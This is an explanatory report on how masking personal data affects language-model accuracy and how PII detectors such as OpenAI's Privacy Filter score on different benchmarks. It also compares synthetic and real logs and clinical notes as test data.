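Some accuracy is lost because masking removes information needed to answer the question. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, which left no way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. The largest loss was on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 0.70 with and without masking, although the average item had 67 masked mentions, close to RGB's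 79. The number of masked details is evidently a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall.

Placeholders can also confuse a model. Asked which country in a masked region had the most Nobel laureates in science, one model answered with a placeholder it had invented, which no software could turn back into a country. If every person in a story becomes [PERSON], the model cannot tell who did what. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with plain type labels and 0.52 with blanks. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

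Surrogates avoid this confusion, but a false detail can mislead the model. If Marta Keller asked which medicines she may keep in stock, and her job had been changed to florist, the advice would be less useful than if her job had been left out. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, compared deletion with replacement on 384 prompts, each containing five personal statements, and had another model score the answers. For specific tasks, answers scored 14.04 points higher when a health detail was deleted than when it was replaced. In personal conversation, they scored 1.64 points higher when it was replaced. The prompts cover six kinds of request and seven kinds of information, so the largest differences may depend on only a few examples.

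Names can also let a model answer from memory. Suppose a model reads an old company report and predicts whether the company's credit rating will fall. If its training data include later news about the company, the name alone may reveal the outcome, and masking the name would lower the score without removing anything useful from the report. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility for credit downgrades and found that memory did not explain the gap between results on original and masked text. Masking had removed informative numbers and names, which changed how the models interpreted the remaining text.

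In other tasks, what a model remembers from training clearly affects its accuracy. When Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested PAPILLON on questions about book and film plots, 80% of the rewritten prompts still named characters. The prompts left out the plot summaries, but the remote model recognised the characters and could still answer. Memory can also lower the raw score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, four of the five models that Deußer and colleagues tested did better after masking, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 0.70 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that familiar names trigger false associations.

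Errors by the masking tool also add to the gap. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 4,648 chat messages that a tutoring platform had masked with Presidio. They judged that in 3,015 of them (65%) the tool had masked something that was not PII. In one message, it had apparently mistaken the decimals in the answer to 9351/7 for a driver's licence number. A model asked to find a pupil's mistake in such a chat would score badly, but a better detector could recover much of the lost accuracy without exposing anyone.

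Scoring errors can also affect the results. Deußer and colleagues describe a medical question that a model answered incorrectly in its raw form and supposedly correctly after masking hid three of the four options. The correct answer is C and the model chose A, so the improvement appears to be a marking error.

They also conclude that anonymisation lowers the scores of more capable models more, because the average score of Qwen2.5-72B fell by 6.9 points and that of the much weaker Teuken-7B by only 2.3. But Teuken's average had less room to fall, since it scored about zero on two of the benchmarks even with raw text. Qwen lost about 10% of its raw average and Teuken about 8%, which is weak support for a general rule about capability.

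### Two models with the same gap

Suppose a support desk tests two assistants on 100 customer messages. For each message, each assistant writes a note to an outside repair firm, which needs to know what is wrong with the card reader but not the customer's phone number. A note counts as correct if it describes the fault accurately.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on raw messages | 90 | 90 |
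| Score on masked messages | 88 | 88 |
| Raw-masked gap | 2 | 2 |
| Raw replies that repeat the phone number | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The gap between accuracy with real names and accuracy with anonymised ones is the same for both assistants because neither score depends on the phone number. The support desk therefore can't use the gap to tell which assistant passes the number on. A third model with a gap of 40 points might never pass it on.

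The desk could change the scoring so that a note with an unneeded phone number counts as wrong. If Model A repeats the number equally often in good and bad notes, its raw score falls from 90 to 63 and its gap becomes −25, while Model B's gap stays at 2. But all of the new information comes from reading the raw replies, and none from the masked messages. The count of zero for Model B is also uncertain, because a model that repeated the number in 3% of replies would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100.

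The gap measures how much accuracy is lost by masking, for one model, one task and one masking tool. Here, masking the messages would lower the desk's accuracy by two points with either assistant and keep every masked phone number out of the notes. A small gap is therefore a good reason to mask the data.

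## OpenAI Privacy Filter: one detector scored on different benchmarks

Masking keeps a phone number out of a support desk's notes only if a detector finds the number first. Published figures for how much the same detector finds can differ widely. Privacy Filter, a free detector that OpenAI released in April 2026, scored about 0.96 on one benchmark and 0.58 on another, and it missed 63.9% of the private details on a third. All three figures could be accurate, because the benchmarks use different texts, definitions of PII and formulas. Some of the figures also come from companies with a competing product.

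### How Privacy Filter labels text

Privacy Filter can run on a laptop, so users can mask text without sending it elsewhere. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it detects eight types of PII: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

The model gives every token one of 33 tags. Each of the eight types has four tags, for a token that begins a passage, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole of it, and the remaining tag marks background text. If "Marta" and "Keller" are one token each, the correct tags are the beginning and the end of a name. The model scores all 33 tags for each token, and a decoder then picks the best-scoring coherent sequence. For example, a sequence can't continue a name that never began. Users can adjust the decoder to start masked passages more readily, which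 finds more PII but also masks more harmless text.

OpenAI first trained the model to generate text. It then replaced the output layer with one that assigns the 33 tags and trained the model again on labelled examples. The examples came from synthetic text and from public datasets, which OpenAI does not name. Where the public data lacked labels, a GPT-5 model supplied them.

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool, and recommends human review in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. The filter can miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, and may do worse in languages other than English. Users can't add a type of PII without retraining the filter. It has labels for Marta Keller's name and phone number but none for her job, so it could leave "vet" in her message even if it made no errors.

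It also relies heavily on nearby words. OpenAI tested it on about 1,200 short synthetic examples in each of three forms. Recall on phone numbers was 0.919 when a description such as "my home landline number" came before the number, 0.574 when it came after, and 0.318 when the number stood alone. Keller gives her number straight after her name, with no such description.

### The score of 0.96

PII-Masking-300k is a synthetic dataset from Ai4Privacy, which publishes masking datasets and models. OpenAI ran Privacy Filter on the dataset's test portion, about 47,700 examples in six European languages, and says it did not train on the rest. The filter's token-level precision was 0.940, its recall 0.980 and its F1 0.960. Its F1 was 0.926 when scored on whole passages, which counted as correct only if the filter marked their exact start and end.

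Before scoring, OpenAI converted the dataset's labels into the filter's eight categories. For example, street, city and postcode all became addresses. It left out types of PII that didn't fit any of the eight. This is a reasonable way to test whether the filter does what its designers intended, but the score isn't lowered when the filter misses types of PII it wasn't designed to detect.

OpenAI also reports a corrected F1 of 0.974. The filter had marked many passages that the dataset did not label as PII, and GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be real PII. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with all of them, so this correction is probably sound. But it only removes apparent false alarms. OpenAI tried the same procedure on passages that the filter had missed, found that reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time, and left those labels unchanged. Neither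 score accounts for identifiers that both the dataset's makers and the filter overlooked.

### RedactionBench and the R-Score

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with much longer documents. The team works at A10 Networks, a network-security company, and compared 35 publicly available models, none of them A10's.

RedactionBench has 200 documents of up to ten pages each. Seven of its eleven domains are ordinary prose and forms (academic, email, financial, government, legal, medical and operational documents), and the other four are code, data files, logs and terminal sessions. The team based 101 documents on real ones, mostly public forms, and generated the other 99. It generated all the logs because the public logs it found contained nothing sensitive. Language models supplied much of the personal detail.

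The annotators marked two kinds of item, following contextual integrity. Mandatory items, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any setting. Whether contextual items need masking depends on who will read the document and why. All other text is treated as background.

The R-Score rewards a tool for masking mandatory items and penalises it for masking background. Contextual items are optional, but a tool that masks part of one loses points for the part it leaves:

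R-Score = Σ(share of each mandatory item masked) / (number of mandatory items + contextual penalties + background penalties)

The contextual penalty is the unmasked share of any contextual item that the tool partly masks. Masking any of the background between two items adds a penalty of 1, or 2 if the tool masks an entire gap of three or more characters.

Take this line, simplified from an example that Brynjólfsson and colleagues use:

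Vehicle: 5N1AT2MK4FC824170 2015 Nissan Rogue plate=321ABC

The vehicle identification number and the plate number are mandatory. The year and model are contextual and form a single passage in the table.

| What the tool masks | Calculation | R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| Both numbers and the year and model | 2 / (2 + 0) | 1.00 |
| Both numbers and half of the year and model | 2 / (2 + 0.5) | 0.80 |
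| Only the vehicle identification number | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| Both numbers and the text "plate=" | 2 / (2 + 2) | 0.50 |
| The whole line | 2 / (2 + 5) | 0.29 |

Leaving the plate number visible lowers the score exactly as much as masking the harmless text "plate=". Masking the whole line exposes nothing, yet it gets the lowest score in the table. The R-Score is useful for comparing tools that have to keep documents readable, but a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that a tool missed 42% of the identifiers.

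Privacy Filter averaged 0.58 across all 200 documents, with 0.78 on legal documents but only 0.23 on logs. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general-purpose model, had the highest overall score at 0.71. Privacy Filter's score is low in absolute terms, but no other specialised detector in this test scored above 0.47.

### What 85 people chose to mask

To check their labels, Brynjólfsson and colleagues recruited 85 US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw extracts of up to 25 lines from 10 or 11 documents and masked whatever seemed sensitive for that type of document, without knowing the annotators' labels. On average, participants masked 89.4% of mandatory items and 47.7% of contextual ones, and left 94.1% of the background unmasked.

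The rate near 50% seems to reflect people having settled but different policies more than everyone being unsure, since some participants masked nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. Two people who saw the same contextual item disagreed about it 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items.

These differences make any single answer key partly arbitrary. The comparison covered 590 mandatory items and 1,928 contextual ones. For the same masking choices, the average participant's recall would be 89% if a benchmark required only the mandatory items, but about 57% if it required both kinds ((0.894 × 590 + 0.477 × 1,928) / 2,518). A detector's recall could likewise change by 30 points or more without any change in what it masks.

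The exact percentages are less certain than they look because many extracts already had some passages masked, sometimes wrongly, when participants opened them. Participants who started closer to the answer key tended to finish closer to it. The study also left out code, logs and other technical files, which ordinary readers would struggle to judge.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues combined the participants' choices by majority vote, using only extracts that started with nothing masked, and obtained an R-Score of 0.77. On the same 48 documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Privacy Filter 0.64. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the annotators more closely than the participants did, but this doesn't necessarily mean it protected privacy better, because the participants lost points mainly by masking too much or too imprecisely.

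### Tests by companies with rival products

The 63.9% figure comes from Opami, a Lisbon startup that launched its own masking model in December 2026. Its founder, Greg Stoos, built both the model and the benchmark and ran every test himself, according to *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmark, OpamiBench Multi, covers 39 languages and has 36,595 details marked as private across 1,558 documents. Opami's model missed 8.3% of those details. The closest competitor, the open model GLiNER2-PII, missed 31.9%, Google's masking service missed 59.5%, and Presidio missed 68.6%.

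Opami has since published the test data, the scoring software and the raw output of every run, so anyone can check the results. It also ran its model on four benchmarks built by others. The model hid between 94.9% and 98.2% of the details and beat every other tool Opami tested. Stoos calls these runs "a cross-check and not an independent test".

Tonic.ai, which sells a masking tool called Textual, tested Privacy Filter the day after its release. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.65 for Privacy Filter and 0.92 to 0.99 for Textual on more than 500 web pages, health records, legal documents and call transcripts. In November, the security company Protegrity released a detector and a benchmark of 8,030 records. Protegrity's model beat Privacy Filter, Presidio and Amazon's detector on that benchmark, according to *資安業者推開源 AI 模型 可辨識 69 種個資且防禦 Prompt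 攻擊* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan.

All three companies came first in their own tests. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company that labels the test data has usually trained its model on the same definition of PII, while its competitors' models learned other definitions. Brynjólfsson and colleagues similarly complain that across the field, each detector has its own set of labels and does best on its own benchmark. The vendors' rankings are therefore weak evidence about which tool is best. Their agreement that Privacy Filter misses a great deal outside PII-Masking-300k is somewhat stronger evidence, partly because OpenAI itself warns that performance may fall on unfamiliar kinds of text.

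### Why the figures are not on one scale

| Test | Who built it | Who ran it | Measure | Privacy Filter's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | Ai4Privacy | OpenAI | F1 over tokens | 0.960 |
| RedactionBench | A10 Networks | A10 Networks | Average R-Score | 0.58 |
| OpamiBench Multi | Opami | Opami | Share of details not fully hidden | 63.9% |
| Tonic.ai's test | Tonic.ai | Tonic.ai | F1 over tokens | 0.18 to 0.65 |

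Labels account for some of the differences. When Opami switched on Presidio's detection of organisation names, the share of details Presidio hid rose from 31.4% to 36.4%, so OpamiBench apparently counts organisations as private details. Privacy Filter has no label for organisations, so it would miss most of them. OpenAI saw a similar effect on SPY, a synthetic set of medical and legal questions in which only details about the person asking count as PII. Privacy Filter also masked details about other people, and its precision was 0.414, with an F1 of 0.545. After training on 10% of SPY's training examples, its F1 rose to 0.962. Much of that improvement probably came from learning SPY's unusual rules rather than getting better at recognising names.

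People using the same set of labels can still disagree about what each label covers. An example email in OpenAI's announcement has its product launch date masked as a private date, although the model card limits that label to dates that identify a private person.

The matching rule can affect the score just as much. On CredData, a collection of computer code containing passwords and other credentials, the same Privacy Filter predictions had an F1 of 0.842 when scored by token and 0.617 when scored by exact passage. Opami counts a detail as hidden only if the tool hides all of it, so a half-hidden address counts as a miss, whereas a token count gives credit for the hidden half.

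The filter's results also depend on its decoder settings. Steele tried 30 settings on four short examples containing 15 private items. With the most aggressive settings, the filter found 14 of the 15, but it made five times as many predictions as with the default and masked words such as "our" and "please" as names. The OpenAI, Opami and Tonic.ai scores would all change with a different setting, and the best setting depends on how much harmless text a user can tolerate losing.

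Tonic.ai's test comes closest to isolating the effect of the texts, because it used only the six labels that both tools predict and counted tokens the way OpenAI did. Privacy Filter's precision was still between 77% and 85%, but its recall was 38% on health records and 10% on web pages, compared with 98% on PII-Masking-300k.

Some of this gap may still come from different definitions of what is private. One of the misses Steele cites is the email address a tea company gives for questions about orders. Privacy Filter aims to mask email addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person, and a shop's public address arguably fits neither description. Web pages are full of such business contacts, so a recall of 10% could partly reflect a disagreement about whether they are private. Health records probably contain fewer of them. After Steele trained Privacy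 Filter on 500 labelled documents from all four domains, its F1 on health records reached 0.92, close to Textual's 0.95. On web pages, its F1 was only 0.45 after training on 500 documents and 0.82 after 10,000.

### From missed items to exposed documents

All these figures are per item or per token, but a clinic releasing a letter needs to know whether any identifier in it is still exposed. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses at least one of *n* identifiers is 1 − *r*ⁿ, where *r* is its recall.

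Privacy Filter's overall F1 of 0.96 happens to be close to its recall for whole passages. OpenAI breaks down the PII-Masking-300k results by language, with recall between 0.937 and 0.969. The average F1 across languages matches the published figure for whole passages, and the average recall is 0.96. The table also includes the recall over tokens, which is 0.98.

| Identifiers in the document | Chance of a miss at *r* = 0.96 | Chance of a miss at *r* = 0.98 |
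|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 18.3% |
| 108 | 98.8% | 88.7% |

Brynjólfsson and colleagues report a median of 3 annotations per text in an Ai4Privacy dataset and 108 in RedactionBench. The Ai4Privacy figure comes from the English part of an older dataset than the one OpenAI used. The RedactionBench figure includes contextual items and can include a first name and a surname as separate annotations, so a typical document has fewer than 108 distinct identifiers. Even so, a detector that masks every identifier in most short synthetic texts could miss at least one in most long documents.

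In practice, misses are not independent. Suppose 100 documents contain 10 identifiers each, and a detector misses 40 of the 1,000. If the misses are independent, about 34 documents will contain at least one. If the detector misses every identifier in four documents with an unfamiliar format and none elsewhere, only those four will be affected. At most, 40 documents will be affected, with one miss in each.

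Misses probably cluster. A form that prints phone numbers without describing them will cause the same error on every line, and Privacy Filter's R-Scores differ widely between legal documents and logs, although those scores also reflect excess masking. The formula therefore probably overstates how many documents contain a miss, while the affected documents expose more than one identifier each. The recall figure used in the formula may cause a larger error in the other direction. At the 36.1% recall that Opami measured, a document with only three identifiers would have a 95% chance of containing a miss if misses were independent.

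Scoring whole documents avoids assuming independence. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million synthetic records, such as medical histories, legal documents and text messages, with about 39 labelled details each. Seven reviewers who did not know the source of each record judged 113 of 128 synthetic records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 records written by people.

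In Kim and colleagues' masking test, a model receives a record and instructions to remove some details and make others vaguer, for example by changing "March 3rd" to "early March". On the ordinary test set, OpenAI's o3 fully succeeded on 70.3% of records, the best result for a general-purpose model. A small model that Kim and colleagues trained for the task reached 72.5%. On a harder set, GPT-5 scored highest at 13.1%, and the small model scored 12.4%.

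This task differs from Privacy Filter's, and a record can fail without exposing a name, for example because the model left a date too precise. But the results show how quickly small error rates add up over a record. If each record had ten details to change and errors were independent, a model would have to handle 96.5% of the details correctly to get 70.3% of records right. If it handled 82% correctly, which might still look respectable as an item score, only about one record in seven would be fully correct.

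## Synthetic logs and records compared with real ones

The 17 RedactionBench logs on which Privacy Filter did badly are synthetic, as is the text used to produce many other published detector scores. Such scores are a fair guide to performance on real text only if the synthetic text is about as difficult and contains the same kinds of identifiers about as often.

### Why researchers invent test data

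The logs and records with the most personal data are the riskiest for organisations to publish. Aghili, Li and Khomh (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, name privacy as the main reason companies don't share their logs. Researchers can get some real medical notes by signing a data-use agreement, but this takes time, which is why *REDACT* left out a well-known clinical collection.

Published logs may contain little worth masking. Brynjólfsson and colleagues generated their own logs because the public ones they found were benign. They also rejected public emails, including the Enron collection, partly because the messages were short and seldom sensitive. Their choice makes sense, since nobody can measure recall on a log with no identifiers, but it means the number of identifiers in these files reflects a design decision rather than what real logs contain.

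Generated details also tend to follow recognisable patterns. Brynjólfsson and colleagues list those they noticed and corrected, many of which also appear in other benchmarks. The surname Okafor appeared in too many documents, account numbers contained runs such as 123456, events happened at exactly 14:00:00 and 15:00:00, and phone numbers used the fictional 555 exchange, as Marta Keller's number (555-0142) does. A detector trained on generated text could learn such patterns and then do better on a generated test than on real documents. The team has not formally measured how realistic its corrected values are.

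Researchers also invent data when real data is hard to obtain. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests how well models summarise system failures. Using real logs would have required access to many companies' systems, so the benchmark starts from 90 published accounts of real failures. For each one, a language model worked out which messages the system might have logged and wrote a program to produce them, about 56,000 lines on average. The program keeps the details consistent, so a request that failed never appears later as a success. Message rates stay constant within each phase of the failure and jump when the next phase begins, a pattern that is rarely so orderly in real logs.

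One advantage of synthetic text is that the software inserting an identifier can record exactly where it put it, whereas people who annotate real text overlook some identifiers. In *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, models sometimes flagged plausible identifiers that the annotators of the real notes had not marked.

### What real logs contain

Suppose the payment company's systems log Keller's request for help. A generated test file might record it in one tidy line:

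```
2026-03-14 14:00:00 INFO ticket opened name="Marta Keller" phone=555-0142 town="Alder Creek"
```

A log from a working system might look more like this invented extract:

```
09:14:02.118 gw-3 heartbeat ok
09:14:07.121 gw-3 heartbeat ok
    [412 similar lines]
09:48:31.904 gw-3 POST /v2/tickets 201 body={"cust":"AC-VET-0031","note":"{\"from\":\"mkeller\",\"cb\":\"5550142\"}"}
09:48:31.911 crm sync AC-VET-0031 mkeller -> queue 7
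09:48:32.040 gw-3 retry AC-VET-0031 note="Marta Kel
09:48:37.125 gw-3 heartbeat ok
```

The second log is harder to mask in several ways. Keller's phone number is missing its hyphen and sits inside one data format nested in another. Her full name is cut off because the system truncated the line. Her customer code appears three times, so a tool has to catch it three times, and anyone who knows the company's numbering scheme can read her town and job from it. Hundreds of other lines contain nothing sensitive, and a tool could wrongly flag any of them.

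*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers, describes real logs in similar terms. Free text mixes with code-like identifiers, entries from different services interleave, and formats change as developers update the software. The most informative events are often rare and buried in routine messages.

Public datasets give some idea of how much sensitive information real logs contain. Aghili, Li and Khomh examined 25 of them, most released unaltered. IP addresses, which identify devices on a network, appeared in 80% of the datasets, and usernames appeared in 8%. For *SDLog* (2025), Aghili, Wu and colleagues then labelled 32,000 lines from 16 of the same datasets. They report results by template, which is a type of message with its variable parts left blank.

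| Source of the log | Templates with anything sensitive | With a network address, host name or port | With a username |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthApp (mobile app) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Windows | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hadoop (data processing) | 58.8% | 14.0% | 0% |
| OpenSSH (remote login) | 88.9% | 70.4% | 48.1% |
| HDFS (file storage) | 100% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Median of all 16 | 32.4% | 11.2% | 0% |

These figures are shares of templates, not lines, and a single template can account for most of a log. Still, they range from 0 to 100%, so no single density of identifiers could be realistic for logs in general.

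They also seem to contradict the finding that public logs are benign, probably because the definitions of sensitive data differ. SDLog counts file paths, port numbers and hardware settings as sensitive, although few of these identify a person. Its two annotators at first agreed only moderately (kappa 0.53), mainly because they differed over IDs and configuration details. After discussing the cases, they reached 0.87 on a new sample. Some technical details do reveal information about people. For example, the host name proxy.cse.cuhk.edu.hk in the public logs places its user in the computer science department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

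Public logs may also be a poor guide to private ones, because organisations choose what to release and some of the datasets date from 2005 or earlier. A payment company's support logs probably contain far more personal data than a supercomputer's logs, so RedactionBench's dense files may resemble the payment company's logs more than the public logs do.

Local ID schemes are easier to detect once someone knows about them. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, found that a tool based on Presidio missed 79.8% of employee numbers. After they added a rule for "EMP-" followed by four to six digits, it missed none. The rule caught every number because their generated prompts used a single format, but a company that has merged with others may use several. Examples from the target system can help in such cases. SDLog found 99.5% of the sensitive items after training on 100 samples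 from the target log.

### Two synthetic copies and their originals

The veterinary study measured how its synthetic notes differed from real ones. A language model wrote templates based on real notes with the identifiers removed, and software then filled the blanks with invented names, dates and places. The table compares these synthetic notes with the 1,249 real notes in the training set.

| | Real notes | Synthetic notes |
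|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 333 | 231 |
| Notes naming a person, among those with any identifier | 76.2% | 100% |
| Notes repeating an identifier, among those with any | 15.5% | 0% |
| Places, as a share of all identifiers | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Dates and times, as a share of all identifiers | 18.4% | 7.5% |

The synthetic notes were shorter even though the prompt specified a length within 30% of the original. They lacked repetition because the method allowed each placeholder only once per note.

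To find out how much this matters, the study trained versions of a detector on the same number of notes, with a growing share of synthetic ones, and tested each version on 3,750 real notes. When trained only on real notes, the detector missed at least one identifier in 3.64% of the test notes. With 95% synthetic notes, this document-level leakage rate rose by half, to 5.45%, while F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.820. Both leakage rates are low partly because only 1,085 of the test notes contain any identifier. Among those notes, the rates are about 13% and 19%.

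Adding synthetic notes to the real ones, instead of replacing them, reduced leakage from 6.32% to 4.02% in one experiment. Most of that reduction seems to come from the extra training, because leakage stayed close to 3.5% for every mixture when all versions trained for the same number of steps.

This experiment concerns training data, but the same gaps would weaken a benchmark. One made from these notes could not show that a detector misses the second mention of a name, and it would barely test the detection of places. Better synthetic data may avoid the problem. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) presents a detector trained entirely on generated text. It achieved the highest F1 of the tools compared on two sets of real documents, one legal and one medical.

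A second synthetic copy, made from security records, matches its original closely by some measures and very poorly by another. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) uses 70,951 records from the incident-response team of Brazil's research and education network, each describing a security flaw that a scanner found on a particular machine. Together the records reveal the internal layout of academic and federal networks, and sharing them would break Brazilian data protection law, so Kapelinski and Kreutz generated a surrogate dataset with the same number of records and the same fields.

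The surrogate reproduces the proportions in six fields with fixed categories. Statistical tests found no significant difference in any of them, as expected, because the software drew the values from the real proportions. It also used the real counts of items per record, such as flaws and tags. The identifiers differ by design. The network addresses come from ranges reserved for private use or documentation, and none of the 9,556 flaws in the real data appears in the surrogate.

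A classifier trained to tell real records from surrogates reached an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Kapelinski and Kreutz attribute this to the descriptions of flaws and their solutions. The scanner's maker wrote the descriptions in the real records, while those in the surrogates come from a public database and differ in length. The two researchers argue that the difference doesn't affect their own experiment, which tests whether models memorise planted records. It would matter more in a test of masking, because a machine name in the middle of a description is probably harder to find than one in a field labelled "host", and descriptions from a public database are unlikely to name anyone's machines.

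### Tidy templates, messy templates and repeated ones

Researchers can also make synthetic text more realistic by adding mistakes. For *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk wrote 10 templates for tidy text and 56 for messy text, eight for each of seven problems, including typos, run-on sentences and switching between English and Spanish. They filled each template ten times with invented details.

| Detector | F1, tidy | F1, messy | Fall |
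|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| spaCy | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.073 |

These modest averages hide the much larger fall in location recall, from 0.725 to 0.457, that Presidio and spaCy share.

Invented town names may account for part of that fall. Both sets use names such as "Kellieborough", so the names alone can't explain the difference, but they may make messy text harder than real names would. In a tidy sentence, a capital letter and the words "lives in" suggest that an unfamiliar word is a town. Without the capital and the punctuation, the detector depends more on recognising the name, and it is far more likely to recognise "boston" than "kellieborough". Running the same messy templates with real town names would separate the effect of the names from that of the messiness.

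The scoring also exaggerates how much Qwen would expose. A detection counts only if it has the right label, and on messy text Qwen often marked a town as part of a street address or labelled a credit card number as a social security number. Its recall on card numbers fell from 1.000 to 0.543, largely for this reason, but a masking tool would still have hidden the mislabelled numbers. Zafar and Nowaczyk conclude that Qwen fails to detect 21.3% of the identifiers in messy text, but the share left completely visible must be smaller.

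They also suggest that the drops they measured would probably be at least as large in deployment, because specialised vocabulary would make the task harder. That is possible, but the town names and the scoring inflate the measured drops. Other failures would plausibly occur with real users too. Presidio missed email addresses written out as "at example dot com", and Qwen produced unreadable output for 14 of the 560 messy examples.

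Filling a template again with new details adds less information than writing a new text. If a detector misses the name in "ticket escalated by Marta Keller", it may well miss the next name in the same sentence. The usual correction for this is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of examples, *m* is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Agyemang and colleagues generated 1,300 prompts from 64 templates, or about 20 per template. If ρ is 0.1, these prompts are worth about 440 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 120, and if every copy of a template gives the same result, they are worth 64. For a measured leak rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points with 1,300 independent prompts and 5.3 points with 120. The true value of ρ is unknown, though anyone with the results for each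 template could estimate it.

Simple templates also affected the main result of *LLM-Redactor* in another way. On 500 PII-heavy prompts, the best combination of methods leaked none of the marked items word for word. Its first step sends any prompt that looks easy to a small model on the user's own computer, where nothing can leak to a provider. That step classified 472 of the 500 prompts as easy, which Agyemang and colleagues attribute to the templates' simple sentences. Masking therefore had to protect only the remaining 28. Even if those 28 were independent, finding no leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10% of prompts sent to the provider, and they come from at most 18 templates. Real prompts would probably be more varied, and more of them might need the remote model.

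### The same detectors on real and synthetic notes

Synthetic tests can make detectors look better or worse than they are. Overestimation is a common worry, and Zhou and colleagues, who built the benchmark of maths-tutoring chats, warn that it can happen when generated text lacks the specialised language, errors and ambiguity of real text.

In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) tested the same detectors on 300 real notes from a Belgian hospital and on a synthetic Dutch benchmark. They trained one of their own detectors on real hospital notes and another on synthetic notes. The table shows the share of identifying characters that each detector found.

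| Detector | Real hospital notes | Synthetic notes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDeID, trained on hospital notes | 98.9% | 96.6% | −2.3 |
| MedDeID, trained on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 99.8% | +3.7 |
| deidentify, an earlier Dutch tool | 86.4% | 76.7% | −9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 90.9% | +6.7 |

Two of the detectors score higher on the synthetic notes than on the real ones, and the other two score lower. Their ranking also changes, whereas in PII-Real the models ranked almost exactly the same on real biographies as on synthetic ones. On real notes, the hospital-trained detector is the best and Qwen is the worst. On synthetic notes, the detector trained on synthetic text is the best and deidentify is the worst. Each of the two MedDeID detectors does better on the kind of text it was trained on, so a synthetic test may favour a tool trained on data generated in a similar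 way.

Real text also varies a lot. On 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, Qwen found only 60.8% of identifying characters, and the detector trained on synthetic notes beat the hospital-trained one by 90.3% to 87.0%. Qwen's results differed more than three times as much between the two kinds of real note as between hospital and synthetic notes. Twenty years earlier, *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification* reported that one tool removed between 94.7% and 99.0% of identifiers from pathology reports, depending on the institution. A test on real data from one hospital can therefore also give a poor estimate of how well a tool will work at another.

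The invented names may be only a small part of the problem. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) tests this by replacing identifiers with realistic surrogates and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. Across 1,750 documents in seven languages, detectors found 75.9% of the original values and 74.7% of the surrogates. This suggests that realistic false names have little effect on detection, although the comparison covers only identifiers that a commercial tool had already found and replaced, which are probably the easier ones, and some of the original documents were synthetic. Hellemans and colleagues likewise found that new names made no significant difference to either of their detectors, but changing how patients' names were formatted cut the hospital-trained detector's recall by 19.2 points on the synthetic notes. If these results hold more widely, inserting surrogates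 into real documents should give a more realistic test than generating whole documents.

### How often identifiers occur

Even if a detector finds identifiers equally well in synthetic and real text, its precision can differ greatly between them. Let *r* be its recall, *f* the share of harmless words that it masks by mistake, and *p* the share of all words that are identifiers. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

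Suppose a detector finds 90% of identifying words and wrongly masks 0.5% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on three logs of 100,000 words each.

| Identifying words | Found | Missed | Harmless words masked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 18,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,800 | 200 | 490 | 78.6% | 0.84 |
| 200 (0.2%) | 180 | 20 | 499 | 26.5% | 0.41 |

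The detector is equally good in all three cases, but its F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.41. The log with the worst score also exposes the fewest identifiers, 20 compared with 2,000. Comparing F1 scores between a dense benchmark and a sparse log is therefore a poor way to tell which one leaves more personal data visible.

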